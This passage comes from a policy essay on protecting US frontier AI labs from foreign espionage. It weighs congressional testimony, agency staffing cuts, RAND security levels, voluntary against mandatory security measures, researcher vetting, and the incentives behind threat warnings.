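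H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence work had "lagged way behind", as Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports. He partly blamed the long focus on terrorism, which had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because the government no longer holds all the important secrets.

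Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said AI would change counterintelligence work, for example by helping to detect human spying. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said many American states were poorly equipped to track Chinese espionage.

The reported testimony included no figures for how far counterintelligence had fallen behind and no account of a theft from an AI lab. Still, McMaster and Buchanan had both seen the system from inside the White House, under presidents of different parties.

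Defense One also compared how the government protects AI and quantum computing. In recent executive orders, the White House told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect quantum research from foreign spies. It has also told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but it hasn't set up a comparable counterintelligence framework for AI.

An order like that for AI would fix a weakness in NSPM-11, which gives the FBI no named role in its partnerships with AI companies. But naming an agency would meet only one part of the test, and the order would still need a deadline, money and some way to tell whether it worked. It would also have less force than an order on quantum research, because the government funds much of the country's quantum research and can attach security conditions to its grants, while frontier AI labs raise most of their money from investors and customers.

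### Fewer people for more work

The agencies that would carry out such an order have been shrinking or taking on other work. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that ODNI would cut its staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. CISA went from roughly 3,400 employees to 2,400 in 2025. For fiscal year 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut $545 million from the FBI's budget and $491 million from CISA's. In October 2025 Senator Mark Warner released figures showing that nearly a quarter of FBI agents were working on immigration enforcement.

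At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in May 2026, one witness said the country's security architecture was "fraying, being dismantled, or falling into disrepair", Legis1 (2026) reported. The witness was describing the system built after September 11, so the remark was mainly about terrorism, but the FBI and ODNI also handle counterintelligence.

None of these numbers is specific to AI labs. ODNI coordinates other agencies, so a large cut there might harm a lab less than the loss of a few experienced agents in San Francisco. The FBI may also have protected its counterintelligence squads when it moved agents to immigration work. But it doesn't publish how many agents work with AI companies, and agencies with fewer people are unlikely to have given the labs much more attention. Private briefings depend on staff time more than almost any other measure does, since someone has to know the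 company and contact it.

### Can voluntary measures stop a determined state?

If a lab couldn't reach RAND's highest security level by buying the best products available, advice that it may ignore seems unlikely to get it there. Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to govern lab security. They rated voluntary cooperation low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that labs would adopt it, and rated a mandatory scheme high on both. The mandatory scheme would include inspections, attempts by government hackers to break in, and penalties as severe as suspending a company's operations.

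The Cipher Brief article on unreleased models cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety manual, which recommends how to handle dangerous microbes, as a precedent for voluntary guidance. The manual is a good model for writing AI guidance, but many laboratories follow it because their funders and the federal rules on dangerous pathogens call for it, and AI guidance has no comparable backing.

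A law wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Congress can't usefully order labs to meet a standard that nobody knows how to meet. Mitch and colleagues also warn that strict rules could keep small companies out of the market and slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on.

Voluntary help can still do a lot against ordinary spying. A lab that moved from level 3 to level 4 would stop most standard operations by state hackers, so a foreign government would have to use one of its few top-priority operations or give up. Threat intelligence, help with vetting and test attacks by government hackers would make it easier for labs to reach level 4.

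The objection is therefore right about the most determined attacks. That is a reason to add a few duties for the handful of companies with the most capable models, but not to drop the voluntary measures. A duty to report suspected theft of model weights would be a good start, because it would be a small burden and wouldn't slow research.

### Would tighter vetting drive researchers away?

American AI depends heavily on people born abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37% in the United States. Many foreign-born researchers remember the China Initiative, and they could work in London, Toronto or Beijing instead. Driving them away through clumsy vetting might harm a lab more than a spy would.

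A lab can avoid most of this when protecting weights. It can vet people according to what they can access, regardless of nationality, and very few need to be able to copy the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with authorized access to the low tens, though others thought that unnecessary or impractical. The special software at level 3 makes it easier to limit access, since researchers can run experiments on a model without handling the weights directly. The strictest checks would then apply to a small group who knew about them when they took the job.

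Know-how is harder to protect by restricting access, because a researcher who can't see the important ideas can't improve them. Government-standard vetting for everyone who knows a valuable technique could cover most of a research department. If a lab required security clearances, which foreign citizens generally can't get, it would have to exclude many of its best people from its most important work.

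Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting programs. That could help if officials checked for particular risks, such as hidden payments or a relative under pressure from a foreign service, but it would do harm if they judged people by citizenship, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A lab should keep the strictest vetting for people with access to its model weights. It should also accept that some know-how will leak, since the alternative is losing the people who produce it.

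### Who gains from the warnings?

Officials who warn about spies may get bigger budgets, and companies that repeat the warning may get government help and a patriotic reason to keep secrets. Security firms gain customers. Writing for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, Bluhm (2026) discussed Trump's memorandum in *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement*. The title is misleading about labs, since the partnerships in NSPM-11 are voluntary.

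Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI, helped fund the study by Mitch and colleagues, although RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate". This was a useful admission because Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the big AI companies support. But he also said that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the government dealt with distillation as well. That claim suits his members, but it is overstated, because a water company that repairs its software is safer even if other developers train models on Claude's answers.

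Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders of this kind often go unnoticed for years. If that is right, a count of known thefts will always be too low. But someone could defend an unfounded warning with the same argument, so it doesn't show that spies have taken any particular lab's weights.

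Public evidence is enough to justify basic protection. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer, and companies have described distillation campaigns based on their own records. The case for costly measures, such as moving research into shielded buildings, depends much more on secret evidence. Officials should have to show that evidence at least to the congressional committees that would fund the measures.

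Companies don't always gain by talking about the threat. OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 breach, and Anthropic had little to gain from confirming that outsiders had got into its business systems. Such a confirmation is better evidence than a general warning, because companies would usually rather keep quiet about these incidents.
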